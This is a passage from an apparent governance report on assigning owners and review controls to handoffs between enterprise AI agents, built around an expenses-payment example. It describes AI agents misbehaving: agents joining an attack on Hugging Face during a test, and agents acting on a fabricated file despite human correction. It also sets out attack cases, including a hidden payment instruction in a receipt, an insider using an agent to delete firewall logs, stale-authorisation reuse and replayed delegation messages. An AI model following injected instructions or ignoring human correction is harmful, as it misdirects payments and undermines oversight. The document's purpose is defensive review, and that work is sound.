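The account an agent uses is often a good clue to its history, because creating a separate identity takes work and a prototype can easily use an existing account. Baron found that 43% of organisations ran agents under shared or generic service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity, with some using several arrangements. Among respondents, 27% estimated that authentication for a typical agent took four or more days of engineering work. Baron suggests that this much work may make shared accounts and inherited permissions a practical shortcut.

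The survey does not show how many of these agents began as prototypes, and an agent may use an employee's identity by design, so that it has no more access than the employee. But a live payments agent probably never had a proper launch review if it runs under the account of the engineer who built the demonstration, or an account with "test" in its name. Other signs are alerts that still go to an engineer who has changed jobs and a risk acceptance that covers only the ten-person trial.

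Some systems never appear in the company's records. The headline finding of the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* suggests that this is common. In another of the group's surveys, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range wide enough to include both a single forgotten experiment and dozens of unapproved systems.

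### Links that arrive with a vendor's product

In the Now Assist case, ServiceNow wrote the default settings and the customer's administrator publishes the agents, but neither has to consider whether two particular agents should work together. ServiceNow cannot know what each customer will keep in its tickets, and an administrator who doesn't know about the connecting components can create part of an orchestration layer without realising it. The customer may also have no machine-learning team to ask, because it bought the agents ready-made.

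A vendor review done before purchase is unlikely to find these links, because they depend on what the customer's administrators do later. The review may cover how the vendor encrypts data and which of its staff can see it. In Check Point's survey, 46% of organisations had no structured security assessment for AI vendors. The others would still need to review the product again after installing it.

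Using several products makes this harder. In the *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* survey, 5% of organisations used a single agent platform, 44% used two or three, and 43% used four or more. Each platform may have its own rules for which agents can find one another. An administrator who switched off agent discovery in one product might not recognise the same feature under a different name in another.

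The evidence is usually in the product's settings and logs. A reviewer may find a team of agents that no design document mentions, a discovery setting left at a default nobody remembers choosing, or log entries of an agent taking part in a task that no one assigned to it. Nobody has approved a connection if the administrator assumes the vendor did and the vendor considers it the customer's choice.

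### What surveys show about responsibility

The table gives four of the surveys on who is responsible for AI security or for what agents do. The CISO (chief information security officer) is the executive in charge of security, and the CIO (chief information officer) runs IT.

| Survey | Respondents and date | Sponsor | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit, which sells access management for agents | Responsibility when an agent takes an unintended or undesired action | Security or IT 28%; development or engineering 25%; business or product owners 18%; unsure 15%; shared 9%; the user who started the task 6% |
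| Check Point | 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals, early 2026 | Check Point, which sells security products | "Primary accountability" for AI security risks and policy enforcement | CISO or security 44%; cross-functional committee 40%; CIO or IT leadership 36% |
| Fastly | 2,000 IT decision-makers in large organisations, last quarter of 2025 | Fastly, which sells cloud and security services | Ultimate responsibility for breaches, and whether responsibility for incidents is clear | CISO 73%; clear 43%, unclear 43% |
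| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals, summer 2025 | Google | Which team leads the protection of AI | Security 53% |

Baron's survey comes closest to addressing who owns agents, since it also asked who decides how agents authenticate and access systems. Security was the most common answer (28%), followed by development or engineering (21%), IT (19%) and identity teams (9%), while another 9% reported no clear owner. Under the heading "No Single Team Owns AI Agent Identity and Access", Baron describes the ownership as fragmented.

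But differences between organisations do not show confusion inside any of them, since one company may clearly assign responsibility to its engineers and another to its security team. Only the answers "no clear owner", "shared" and "unsure" could directly indicate a gap, and the last two are ambiguous. A respondent may be unsure because nobody told them about an arrangement that works well. Shared responsibility can also work well. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, drawing on Fastly's research, reports that 62% say it improves incident response times.

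The answers also don't show what kind of responsibility the respondents meant. Someone who says that security is responsible for an agent's unwanted action might mean that security investigates it, that security approved the agent, or that the CISO gets the blame. Engineers could still be responsible for correcting it. None of these answers identifies who accepted the risk.

The three most common answers in Check Point's survey add up to 120%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one, although the question asked for primary accountability. Check Point concludes that responsibility is spread too broadly to work in practice. The overlap could reflect that, but some respondents may also have chosen both the CISO and a cross-functional committee because the CISO chairs the committee.

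Check Point also asked respondents how generative AI had changed their network traffic, and 17% reported communication between agents, the least common of the six changes listed. This fits Reid and colleagues' finding that few organisations had deliberately connected their agents. Many people who answer questions about agent ownership have therefore probably never had to decide who owns a link between two agents.

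Fastly asked about security incidents in general, including software bugs and outside attacks. According to the text of its summary, 51% of firms that call themselves "AI-first", meaning that they built AI into their core processes from the outset, are unclear about who owns incidents, compared with 23% of other firms. A graphic in the summary gives the 51% figure without limiting it to AI-first firms. The AI-first firms may differ in other ways, such as size or industry, so the comparison does not show that AI caused the confusion. They were also more likely to hold the CISO ultimately responsible for a breach (79%, compared with 57%), so a firm can evidently name who will answer for a breach and still leave its staff unsure who should deal with it.

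Small changes in a survey's wording or subject can produce very different results. In Baron's survey, 9% of respondents reported no clear owner for agents' access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI* reports that 51% of respondents to a survey about the identities that software uses had no clear ownership or accountability. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), 78% of 650 CISOs said they had created dedicated security teams for AI agents, while Cyera's *2025 State of AI Data Security Report* (2025) found that only 7% of organisations had a dedicated AI governance team. Some of this difference may reflect a year of growth, and CISOs may overstate what they have set up. A governance team is also not the same as a security team. Neither the 78% nor the 7% figure is a safe basis for estimating how many organisations have somebody who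 examines handoffs.

Even a precise count of agents with owners would not show whether anyone owns the links between them. In the *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* survey, which the agent-security company Zenity commissioned, only 15% of organisations said that 76–100% of their agents had defined ownership. The most common answer was 26–50%, which 34% chose. The expenses company could score 100% on this measure by listing an owner for the expenses assistant and another for the payments agent, but the rule that lets one instruct the other would still have no owner.

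The four surveys in the table are also limited by whom they sampled. They questioned security professionals, IT professionals or IT decision-makers, but not the machine-learning engineers and product managers who often build orchestration layers, so the results mostly reflect the security and IT side. Interviews with both sides about the same system would be more informative, particularly if each team were asked separately who had approved a specific handoff. Respondents may also define "agent" differently. The Cloud Security Alliance saw signs of this in a survey it ran with Strata, where the numbers of agents that organisations reported suggested confusion over which agents count as autonomous.

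The sponsors of all four surveys sell security or cloud products, and Aembit and Google helped to write the questions in theirs. This affects which problems the surveys cover, though it doesn't make the answers false. Aembit's survey, for instance, is mostly about identity and access, which is what the company sells. None of the four measured how often a new handoff misses review or how often a prototype goes live with its original routing rule. They do suggest that an organisation shouldn't assume its staff know who is responsible for an agent. To find out whether anyone is responsible for a particular handoff, the organisation has to check its own records.

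### The attack on Hugging Face

An article in Infosecurity Magazine opens with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents joined during a cybersecurity test, and discusses who is accountable when an agent can move across systems and organisational boundaries. Its answer, which is about incidents in general, is that one team may own the vulnerability, another the affected infrastructure and a third the response.

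The article does not identify who was responsible for isolating or configuring OpenAI's test environment, nor does it claim that nobody was. A test environment with a clear owner can still fail if the owner makes a mistake or knowingly accepts a risk. The attack would therefore be evidence of an ownership gap only if an official account established that nobody had been responsible for the isolation or the settings. Even without that evidence, the article gives boards useful advice, which is to ask who accepted a known risk when an organisation puts off dealing with it.

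## Mapping the layer and assigning an owner

The expenses company can find out who controls its routing rule by mapping the links between its agents and writing a name against each one. The mapping comes first because the company cannot assign an owner to a link it has not found. Somebody lists the agents, draws the links, marks what the agents share, and then fills in a table of who controls each link. A short exercise afterwards tests whether the people in the table can act.

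Suppose the system has grown to six agents. Staff still talk to the expenses assistant, which is now an orchestrator that calls five specialists: a receipt reader, a policy checker, a currency converter, the payments agent, and an email agent that writes to staff and hotels. All six run on a vendor's platform whose default setting lets agents find one another, as the default in Now Assist did.

### Listing the agents

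The company should list the agents that are actually running, since a register of approved systems omits any that were never registered. It can look for them in the agent platform's console, the list of service accounts, the bills from model providers and the logs. For each agent, the company needs to know which account the agent uses, which tools it can call, what it reads, who can edit its prompt and whether it can create other agents.

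The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, whose recommended outcomes include an inventory of AI systems. NIST's *Govern*, part of the framework's playbook, suggests making a specific person or team responsible for maintaining the inventory. It also suggests recording contact details, incident plans and links to source code. The playbook recommends covering every system, or at least the high-risk ones. Such an inventory could still list the whole expenses service as a single entry, so the company has to list the six agents separately.

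Some of the agents may belong to other organisations. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers may already be dealing with their agents. If a hotel uses an agent to answer the email agent's request for a missing receipt, the hotel's agent is now part of the system, but the expenses company doesn't control its prompt or tools. But if a vendor runs an agent for the company, Reid and colleagues consider it one agent that the two deploy jointly, so it needs one line in the list, with both organisations' responsibilities recorded.

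### Drawing the links

A grid is easier to check than a diagram. The company writes the six agents down the side as senders and across the top as receivers. Excluding the six squares that pair an agent with itself, the grid has 30 possible delegation links. The design uses only five of these, from the expenses assistant to each specialist.

Every square starts as "designed" or "possible". Someone may change "possible" to "closed" after finding the setting or permission that blocks the link and sending a harmless request to confirm that it fails. Telling the email agent in a prompt never to contact the payments agent does not close that link, because the connection still works if the model ignores the instruction.

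The table compares a design in which one orchestrator calls every specialist with a system in which all agents can discover one another.

| Agents | Links with one orchestrator | Links if all can discover one another | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 7 | 6 | 42 | 36 |
| 12 | 11 | 132 | 121 |

With n agents, the difference is n(n − 1) − (n − 1) = (n − 1)², so the number of links that nobody designed grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. A seventh agent adds one link to the orchestrator design but 12 with open discovery, because it can give work to each of the existing six and each of them can give work to it. The four-agent row matches a diagram in Reid and colleagues' framework, which shows one central agent connected to three others inside a single organisation. A reviewer would see three connections in such a diagram and would need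 the platform's settings to learn whether there were really 12.

Of the 25 undesigned links at the expenses company, 20 run between specialists. The company can close these by switching off discovery, provided nothing else connects the agents. The other five run from the specialists back to the expenses assistant, and are harder to close because the specialists have to reply. A reply should only report a result. But if the receipt reader repeats a hidden instruction from a hotel's PDF and the assistant acts on it, the receipt reader has in effect given the assistant work. The company should mark these five links as possible until it has limited what the assistant will accept in a reply.

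The map should show links rather than whole routes. A person can check 30 squares in an afternoon, and closing one link removes every route that uses it. With open discovery, a request could reach the payments agent by 325 routes without passing through any agent twice (5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120, counting routes that involve one to five other agents), and nobody will review that many.

### Marking shared memory, tools and credentials

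Agents can also pass work to one another through shared resources, so the next step is to mark every file, database, memory store, tool and credential that more than one agent uses. For each shared store, the company records which agents can write to it and which can read it. If three agents can write to the claims spreadsheet, four can read it, and two of these can do both, the spreadsheet creates up to 3 × 4 − 2 = 10 links. A folder that all six agents can read and edit creates all 30 possible links, including the 20 that the company thought it had closed by switching off discovery.

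Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a shared digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of the list. Other agents found the file and took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The models are now old and nobody attacked the system, but the file influenced agents that had received no message about it. A map of messages alone would have missed that connection.

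If the policy checker and the payments agent share an account, any permission the company grants to one also goes to the other, and the payment system's log cannot show which of them made a payment. Revoking the shared credential also stops both agents, so the company can't name a person who is able to stop only one. It should give them separate accounts before it goes further.

The map needs to mark any tool whose behavior another agent can change. For example, the currency converter might store exchange rates in a table that the payments agent's tool reads when it calculates a transfer. Anyone who can mislead the currency converter can then change the amount of a payment without sending the payments agent anything.

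### Filling in the ownership table

For each link and each control on it, the company now records who can change it, who approves changes, whom to call when it fails and who can stop it. The list of people who can make changes should come from the permissions in each system. If only the product manager is supposed to edit the payments agent's prompt but 14 people have editing rights in the console, the record should list all 14.

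A first attempt at part of the table might look like this.

| Link or control | Who can change it | Who approves changes | Whom to call when it fails | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link from expenses assistant to payments agent | Product engineers | *Blank* | Product engineer on call | Product engineer on call |
| Payments agent's prompt | Product manager | Product manager | Machine-learning lead; application security lead | Product engineer on call |
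| Payments agent's credential | Identity team | Head of finance systems | Identity engineer on call | Identity engineer on call; head of finance systems |
| Agent discovery setting | Platform administrator | *Blank* | Vendor's help desk | Platform administrator |
| Shared claims spreadsheet | Finance staff; three agents | Head of finance systems | Finance systems desk | *Blank* |

The blank in the first row is the gap that let the £900 payment through. Any product engineer can connect the two agents, and no one is responsible for judging whether they should be connected. The cell beside the spreadsheet is blank because nobody can stop agents reading the file without also taking it away from finance staff, who need it all day. To fill that cell, the company must first build a separate switch for the agents' access and then decide who may use it.

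Two names in one cell can be a gap or a sensible precaution, depending on the column. Listing two contacts for the payments agent's prompt creates a gap, because each may expect the other to respond. The company should choose one to take the first call. Listing two people who can revoke the credential is useful if either can act alone, since one may be asleep. If two people approve changes, the table has to state whether a change needs both approvals or only one. Otherwise, when one approver refuses a change, an engineer can take it to the other.

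An entry can also be filled in but wrong. The product manager both changes and approves the payments agent's prompt, so no one independent approves the changes. The vendor's help desk can explain the discovery setting but does not know which of the company's agents should work together.

The full grid would need 30 × 4 = 120 cells, which few people would keep up to date. The company can reduce the number by closing links. It would then need a row for each of the five designed links, one for the discovery setting that closes the 20 links between specialists, and one for the rule on what the expenses assistant accepts in a reply. That makes seven rows and 28 cells, plus a few for shared stores and credentials. The discovery setting deserves more attention than any single link, because one careless change to it reopens 20 links.

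The format of a handoff is also a control. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed fields instead of free text, partly because they give the company a place to attach logging and checks. At the expenses company, if the format had no field for a bank account, the payments agent would have to look up the account in the payroll records, and no field could carry an account number hidden in a receipt. Anyone who can add a field can undo that protection, so the format needs its own row.

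Dave Vellante and Krista Case suggest similar questions for agents in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026): what each party is allowed to do, who has the power to halt it, who can supply evidence afterwards and who bears the cost of a failure. This is analysts' opinion, but the last two questions are useful additions. To cover evidence, the company can treat handoff logs as another control and name someone to keep them. Who bears the cost depends on who accepted the remaining risk, so the company should put the finance director's acceptance at the top of the table, with its date and the links it covers.

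### Testing the owner with an incident exercise

A complete table may still contain people who do not know they are in it, or who lack the access they need. An exercise of less than an hour will usually reveal this. For the link to the payments agent, it could run as follows:

1. The organiser rings the person the table gives for failures, using only the contact details recorded there, and reports that the payments agent has just paid an unapproved £900 claim.
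2. The person who can stop the link closes it from their own account, without help from the engineer who built it.
3. The organiser sends a harmless test claim to confirm that the payments agent no longer acts on the assistant's requests, then tries the same thing through the shared spreadsheet.
4. Somebody checks whether claims that were already waiting still go through.
5. The group agrees who may reopen the link and what that person needs to see first.

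The company can rehearse in a test copy, but people often have wider permissions there, so it should run the second step on the live system at least once, during a quiet hour. The exercise has failed if the on-call engineer has to ask a colleague for a password, even if they eventually close the link.

How quickly an owner can stop an agent also matters. If the payments agent pays one claim every 20 seconds and the owner needs 25 minutes to stop it, 75 payments will go out first. At £62 each, that is £4,650. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. They also said that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners. Where the likely loss is too large, the company needs a control that acts without waiting for the owner, such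 as a limit on the number of payments per hour. The limit then needs its own row in the table, because somebody can raise it.

Deloitte, which advises companies on this kind of governance, similarly recommends rehearsing events such as prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, and measuring how long it takes to revoke an agent's access. It also suggests tracking the percentage of agents that have an owner. Revocation time is the better measure here because measuring it requires someone to remove the access.

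### Choosing the accountable owner

The table divides the work among several people, but someone also has to answer for the whole layer, including links not yet in the table. An accountable owner is the one named person or role that answers for a control and has the power to change it or stop the system. Organisations have four main options for assigning one, and the right choice depends mostly on how much harm a link can do and which teams already hold the controls.

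#### The product or machine-learning team

The team that built the layer understands it best. Its engineers know why the expenses assistant sends some claims straight to the payments agent and others to the policy checker, and they can change a prompt or close a link within minutes. An outside owner would have to ask them how the system works. Making that team the owner suits a small company, or a system whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as one that drafts replies for people to check.

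When this arrangement fails, it is usually because the team treats a security decision as a product decision. If valid claims get stuck, the quickest fix is to loosen the payments agent's conditions, and the team that hears the complaints also decides whether to do so. The team may also know little about other products' agents, so it can miss a link from one of them to its own.

#### Application security

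Application security engineers already know the confused deputy problem from ordinary software, and they don't have to meet the product's deadlines. In many companies they can also hold back a release. They are strong owners where a false request could move money or expose personal records, provided some of them can read prompts and test agents.

Often, though, the security team is named as owner but lacks the access the role requires. If its lead cannot edit the routing rule or switch off the payments agent, the lead is not an accountable owner in the sense used here, even if the register lists them as one. Review requests can also pile up, and engineers who wait two weeks for an answer about one line in a settings file will be tempted not to ask about the next one.

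Deloitte similarly wants the CISO to help define controls and escalation without becoming "the default owner of the business outcome". Yet in the same article it suggests that CISOs could lead the development and ownership of the systems that control agents' authority. The two recommendations are compatible if security runs the switch that limits what the payments agent can do, while a finance manager answers for the decision to pay claims this way.

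#### A central agent platform team

A company with dozens of agents on one or two platforms may do better with a central team that runs the platform. Such a team can switch off discovery by default, require a fixed handoff format and keep one set of logs, so that individual products don't have to build these protections themselves. It is also the only one of the four that would naturally notice an agent from the travel department reaching the payments agent.

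The central platform team's knowledge is broad but shallow. It can see that two agents are connected, but it may not know whether a hotel refund should trigger a payment, so it may approve any request that uses the right form. It also cannot see links outside its own platform, such as those created when a department buys a product with built-in agents. These links are easy to overlook if everyone believes that the platform team owns "the agents".

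#### A split by control under one accountable person

In this arrangement, each control stays with the team that understands it. The identity team keeps the payments agent's credential, the product team keeps the routing rule, the finance systems team keeps the approvals database, and one person is responsible for the combination. This suits larger organisations, where different teams usually own the controls already and moving them would take years.

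SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, makes a good case for dividing AI security into governance, agent identity, application security and fraud, and giving each to a team that already has the relevant skills. It argues that a single team will leave gaps. For example, a governance and compliance team responsible for all AI security may not know how to find vulnerabilities in applications.

A single handoff can cross these boundaries. Under SC Media's division, limits on delegation belong with agent identity, while prompt injection belongs with application security. The hotel receipt with a hidden payment instruction involves both. A cross-functional council is supposed to identify gaps between the areas and escalate those that need an executive decision, but it does not run any of the controls. Unless one person can order both teams to act, neither may deal with the hidden instruction, which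 is the kind of gap the division was meant to avoid. This option typically fails when the accountable person can only ask the other teams for help.

Deloitte's version assigns a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner to each significant use of AI, and makes one person accountable for the outcome. It also calls for a written record of who can approve deployment and who can pause the system.

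The expenses company should probably choose the split, because a payment to a stranger is hard to recover and three teams already share control. The head of finance systems would be a reasonable accountable person if the company lets that role stop the payments agent without asking the product team. In a firm of 20 people, the same split would produce a table with only two names in it, and the product lead could own the layer as long as somebody else approved its security.

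### What a committee can own

Many companies respond to unclear ownership by forming an AI governance committee. A committee is a good place to make policy because it can bring finance, legal, security and product staff into one decision, such as a rule that no agent may move money solely on the basis of another agent's message. It can also settle disputes that would otherwise remain unresolved. NIST suggests that organisations can set up board committees to oversee AI risk and connect them to their wider risk management.

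A committee can approve changes to a control but is poorly placed to own it. Suppose the ownership table lists a committee as the owner of the link to the payments agent, and the committee meets on the first Tuesday of each month. A request that arrives at a random time will wait about 15 days on average. The committee cannot edit a routing rule, and nobody can call it between meetings to close the link urgently. If it has given its chair standing authority to close the link between meetings, and the chair has the access to do so, the chair is the owner and the table should name the chair.

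SC Media accepts this limit in its proposal, where the council's representatives keep operational ownership in their own teams. It also describes the opposite mistake, a governance committee with no authority over what the identity team does with agents. Such a committee could ban the link between the expenses assistant and the payments agent without affecting either agent.

### Why the builder should not be the only approver

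Reid and colleagues include separation of duties among the practices that companies can carry over from managing people. No single person should be able to both start and approve an action with serious consequences. Most finance departments already apply this to payments. An employee who could both submit and approve a claim could commit fraud alone, and an engineer who can both connect an agent to the payment system and approve the connection has similar power over many more claims.

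When people review their own changes, dishonesty is probably a smaller risk than overlooking a problem. The product manager who loosened the payments agent's prompt was trying to help staff whose valid claims were stuck. As the reviewer, the same person would have approved the change, because they were thinking about rejected claims and not about who could now cause a payment. NIST gives groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy (reluctance to abandon something after investing in it) as reasons for keeping testers independent of developers. It suggests separate management for the two groups, and testers may report through the risk function or directly to executives.

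Having someone outside the product team approve changes takes time. If the team makes ten changes a week and an outsider needs two hours to understand each one, review takes 20 hours a week, and the team has to wait. The company can reserve outside approval for changes that affect what an agent may do at another agent's request. If only two of the ten changes do, review takes four hours. Closing a link should not need approval, because a delay would prolong the damage, but reopening it should need approval.

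The second drawback is that an approver from another team may not know how the model interprets a prompt or which claims are unusual, and may approve a change because the explanation sounded competent. In one respect, this is worse than having no outside approver, because everyone afterwards believes that somebody checked. The builder therefore has to take part in the review and show the approver what happens when a false claim arrives, but the approver makes the decision.

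Small companies often object that they have no independent team to spare. Some industries use "lines of defence", in which separate teams answer for development, risk management and audit. NIST acknowledges that this may be impractical for a smaller organisation and offers "effective challenge" as an alternative, in which experts question important design decisions and have enough authority to change the design. At a 20-person firm, an engineer from another product and the person who signs off the accounts could do this together. Neither should report to the person whose design they are questioning, at least for this purpose.

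### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the outcomes that the framework hopes organisations will achieve. Several concern roles:

- The organisation documents roles and lines of communication for managing AI risk and makes them clear to teams and individuals (Govern 2.1).
- Executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI (Govern 2.3).
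- Policies distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems from those who oversee them (Govern 3.2).
- Regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both (Measure 1.3).
- People have assigned responsibilities, which they understand, for disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use (Manage 2.4).

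These outcomes support most of the ownership table, and Manage 2.4 is a good reason to run the exercise, since a name in a cell does not show that the person understands the responsibility. But the framework is voluntary and under revision, and NIST states that its actions are not a checklist. It is also written in terms of AI systems, not links between agents, though NIST does recognise that people in charge of one part of the AI lifecycle often lack full visibility or control over the others.

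The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter, because an organisation must meet its requirements to be certified. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), as the standard is titled, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and its clause 5.3 covers roles, responsibilities and authorities. According to guides from Tech Jacks Solutions and ControlCase, the clause requires top management to assign the relevant roles, including somebody to ensure that the management system conforms to the standard and somebody to report on its performance to top management.

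Both roles concern the management system, the organisation's set of policies and processes for AI. A company could fill them with two capable people and still have nobody who can close the link to the payments agent. The standard allows this gap because, according to its introduction, it avoids specific guidance on management processes and organisations should fit the system into their existing structure.

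Annex A of the standard adds controls that address the problem more directly. Cyberday's *A.3.2*, a software vendor's guide to one of these controls, describes it as requiring organisations to document and assign all AI roles and responsibilities. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a company must list every Annex A control in a Statement of Applicability and justify including or excluding it. An auditor may therefore ask how the company has applied A.3.2, and the ownership table would be a much more specific answer than an organisation chart.

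Another control, A.10.2, is relevant to links that arrive with a vendor's product. Aviso Consultancy summarises it as a requirement to allocate responsibilities across an AI system's life cycle between the organisation and its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. For the discovery setting, the expenses company could ask the vendor to give notice before changing the default, and make its own platform administrator responsible for checking the setting after each update. The company would also be responsible for deciding which of its agents may find the payments agent.

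## Questions to add to the standard architecture review

Once the expenses company has mapped its links and named an owner for each control, an architecture reviewer knows whom to ask about how the agents work together. The ten questions below cover the parts of a handoff that API, infrastructure and identity reviews tend to leave out. Most of the evidence comes from small tests on the running system, because a design document cannot show how it handles a false request.

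The questions draw mainly on three publications. OWASP (2025), a community organisation that publishes free security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with the risks numbered ASI01 to ASI10. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies issued their joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to a notice from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. Reid and colleagues completed their framework that August.

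| | Question | Evidence to ask for | Answer that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which agents can call which others? | The grid of links, with a failed test call for each link marked closed | "Only the orchestrator calls the payments agent; it's on the diagram" |
| 2 | Whose authority does the receiving agent act on? | A token or log entry from a real task that names both the user and the agent | "It uses the service account" |
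| 3 | How does the receiver check the sender and the authority behind the request? | A request from the genuine expenses assistant for an unapproved claim, and its rejection | "All messages between agents are signed" |
| 4 | Does authority narrow at each handoff? | The permissions in force before and after one handoff, side by side | "Every agent has least privilege" |
| 5 | Can untrusted content influence which agent runs next, and does it keep its origin label? | A test receipt containing an instruction, followed through every handoff | "We filter for prompt injection" |
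| 6 | Are approvals gates? | Attempts to pay with the approval missing, refused and timed out | "A manager sees every payment" |
| 7 | What memory do the agents share? | Read and write permissions for each store, and the effect of a false test entry | "Agents communicate only through the orchestrator" |
| 8 | Does stopping a supervisor stop its sub-agents? | A stop in the middle of a task, then a list of what is still running | "We can switch off the expenses assistant" |
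| 9 | Can the logs rebuild the chain? | One past payment, traced to the original request by somebody outside the team | "We log everything" |
| 10 | Who can change any of this without review? | Editing rights for each prompt, setting and message format | "Only the product team" |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reviewer could reject the payments agent on that advice alone. The questions are for companies that have decided to run such an agent anyway, or whose low-risk agents can reach a riskier one through a handoff.

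### 1. Which agents can call which others?

A reviewer can judge a link between agents only if someone has listed it. The most reliable control is an allow list kept outside the agents. The platform, or a gateway in front of each agent, stores the permitted combinations of sender, receiver and task type, and refuses every other request regardless of what the prompts contain.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents running, and refusing any agent or key not in it. But a registry that correctly lists the expenses company's six agents could still permit all 30 links among them, so the allow list has to cover pairs of agents. A weekly comparison will miss most sub-agents that run for only four minutes, so the platform should register each agent on creation or refuse to start it.

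An allow list needs persistent agent identity, meaning each agent has its own key and its own identifier, which stays the same when the company restarts the agent or moves it to another server. A temporary sub-agent also needs an identifier and a record of which agent launched it.

An agent's identity does not show whether it still behaves as it did when the reviewer tested it. The product manager can rewrite the payments agent's prompt without changing the agent's key. The joint guidance suggests attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected code. The company could include the prompt in that proof, but the proof cannot cover a receipt that the agent reads ten seconds later.

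### 2. Whose authority does the receiving agent act on?

The answer "It uses the service account" should fail because it covers only the agent's authority and not the requester's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

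The system should allow an operation only if both the requester and the agent have the authority for it. If U is the set of operations the requester may cause and A is the set the agent may carry out, the permitted set is U ∩ A. Deleting firewall logs is in A but not in U, so the system refuses the request. When an employee asks the agent to pay expenses, the intersection contains only payments of that employee's approved claims.

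One way to implement this is OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693), an internet standard that lets an authorisation server issue a token naming both the user and the agent acting for that user. The token may also list earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard those names are for information only and must not be used in access decisions. ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users* reports related advice from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, to separate an agent's own permissions from those it uses on a person's behalf.

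Requiring both authorities helps little if the user has broad rights and somebody else wrote the instruction, as in the Now Assist case. Scheduled work is also harder to handle because no user is present. If the expenses assistant processes waiting claims overnight, each claim has to carry the claimant's identity, or the assistant will fall back on the service account.

### 3. How does the receiver check the sender and the authority behind the request?

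The payments agent can apply several checks to a message, and each one lets some false requests through.

| Check | What it establishes | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates | Which two systems are connected | Any request from the genuine expenses assistant |
| Signature on the message | The holder of the assistant's key sent exactly this text | The unapproved £900 claim |
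| Freshness check, using a time and a number that the sender never reuses | The message is not a replay of an old one | A new false request |
| Fixed message format | The fields are present and of the right type | A false claim in the right format |
| Lookup in the approvals database | A manager approved this claim for this amount | An approved claim with a changed bank account, unless the agent also looks up the account |

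The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS for calls between agents to ensure non-repudiation, meaning a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS does not normally achieve this, because it authenticates the connection but leaves no signed copy of the message for an auditor. The guidance separately recommends signing commands, which does leave a signed copy.

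Summaries of OWASP's ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", differ on how far the checks should go. Microsoft attributes the risk to weak authentication or integrity checks. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* adds a lack of semantic validation, which means checking what a message asks for. A reviewer using Microsoft's shorter definition could accept signed messages as sufficient. Message freshness also matters, and *OWASP ASI07* by PointGuard AI, which sells agent security products, lists replayed delegation messages that restore access the original sender has since lost.

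The company could reduce a structured handoff to three fixed fields: a task identifier, an action and a claim number. The payments agent would then look up everything else in records that the expenses assistant cannot edit. The assistant could still send the wrong claim number, and if a manager had approved that claim, every lookup would succeed.

The receiver should repeat the authority check at each privileged action. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a support system checks permissions only at start-up and relies on the stored result afterwards. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the old decision to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A central policy service that decides on every request would prevent this reuse, but it would not help if the policy were too permissive. The company also has to decide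 whether payments stop when the service is unavailable. They should, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by overloading the service.

### 4. Does authority narrow at each handoff?

Least privilege usually limits what an agent's account may ever do, but a handoff needs a narrower permission that covers only the current task. For claim 4127, a token like those in *Delegation Without Trust* might allow one payment of up to £62, to the account in the claimant's payroll record, within ten minutes. A repeated message then couldn't cause a second payment.

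OWASP's ASI03, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", covers the absence of such limits. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* gives the example of a manager agent that hands its full access to a worker agent with a narrow job. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a related fault in which a verifier, an agent that should only check others' work, inherits permissions and starts carrying out tasks itself.

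The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also bar agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The company can use that record to cancel the first grant and every grant derived from it.

A person or program still has to turn a task into a list of permissions. For an expense claim, ordinary code can copy the limits from the claim record. For "fix the failing tests", nobody knows in advance which files the agent will need. If a language model writes the list, a hidden instruction can widen it up to the limit of the parent's authority. The reviewer should therefore ask both what the token contains and what writes it.

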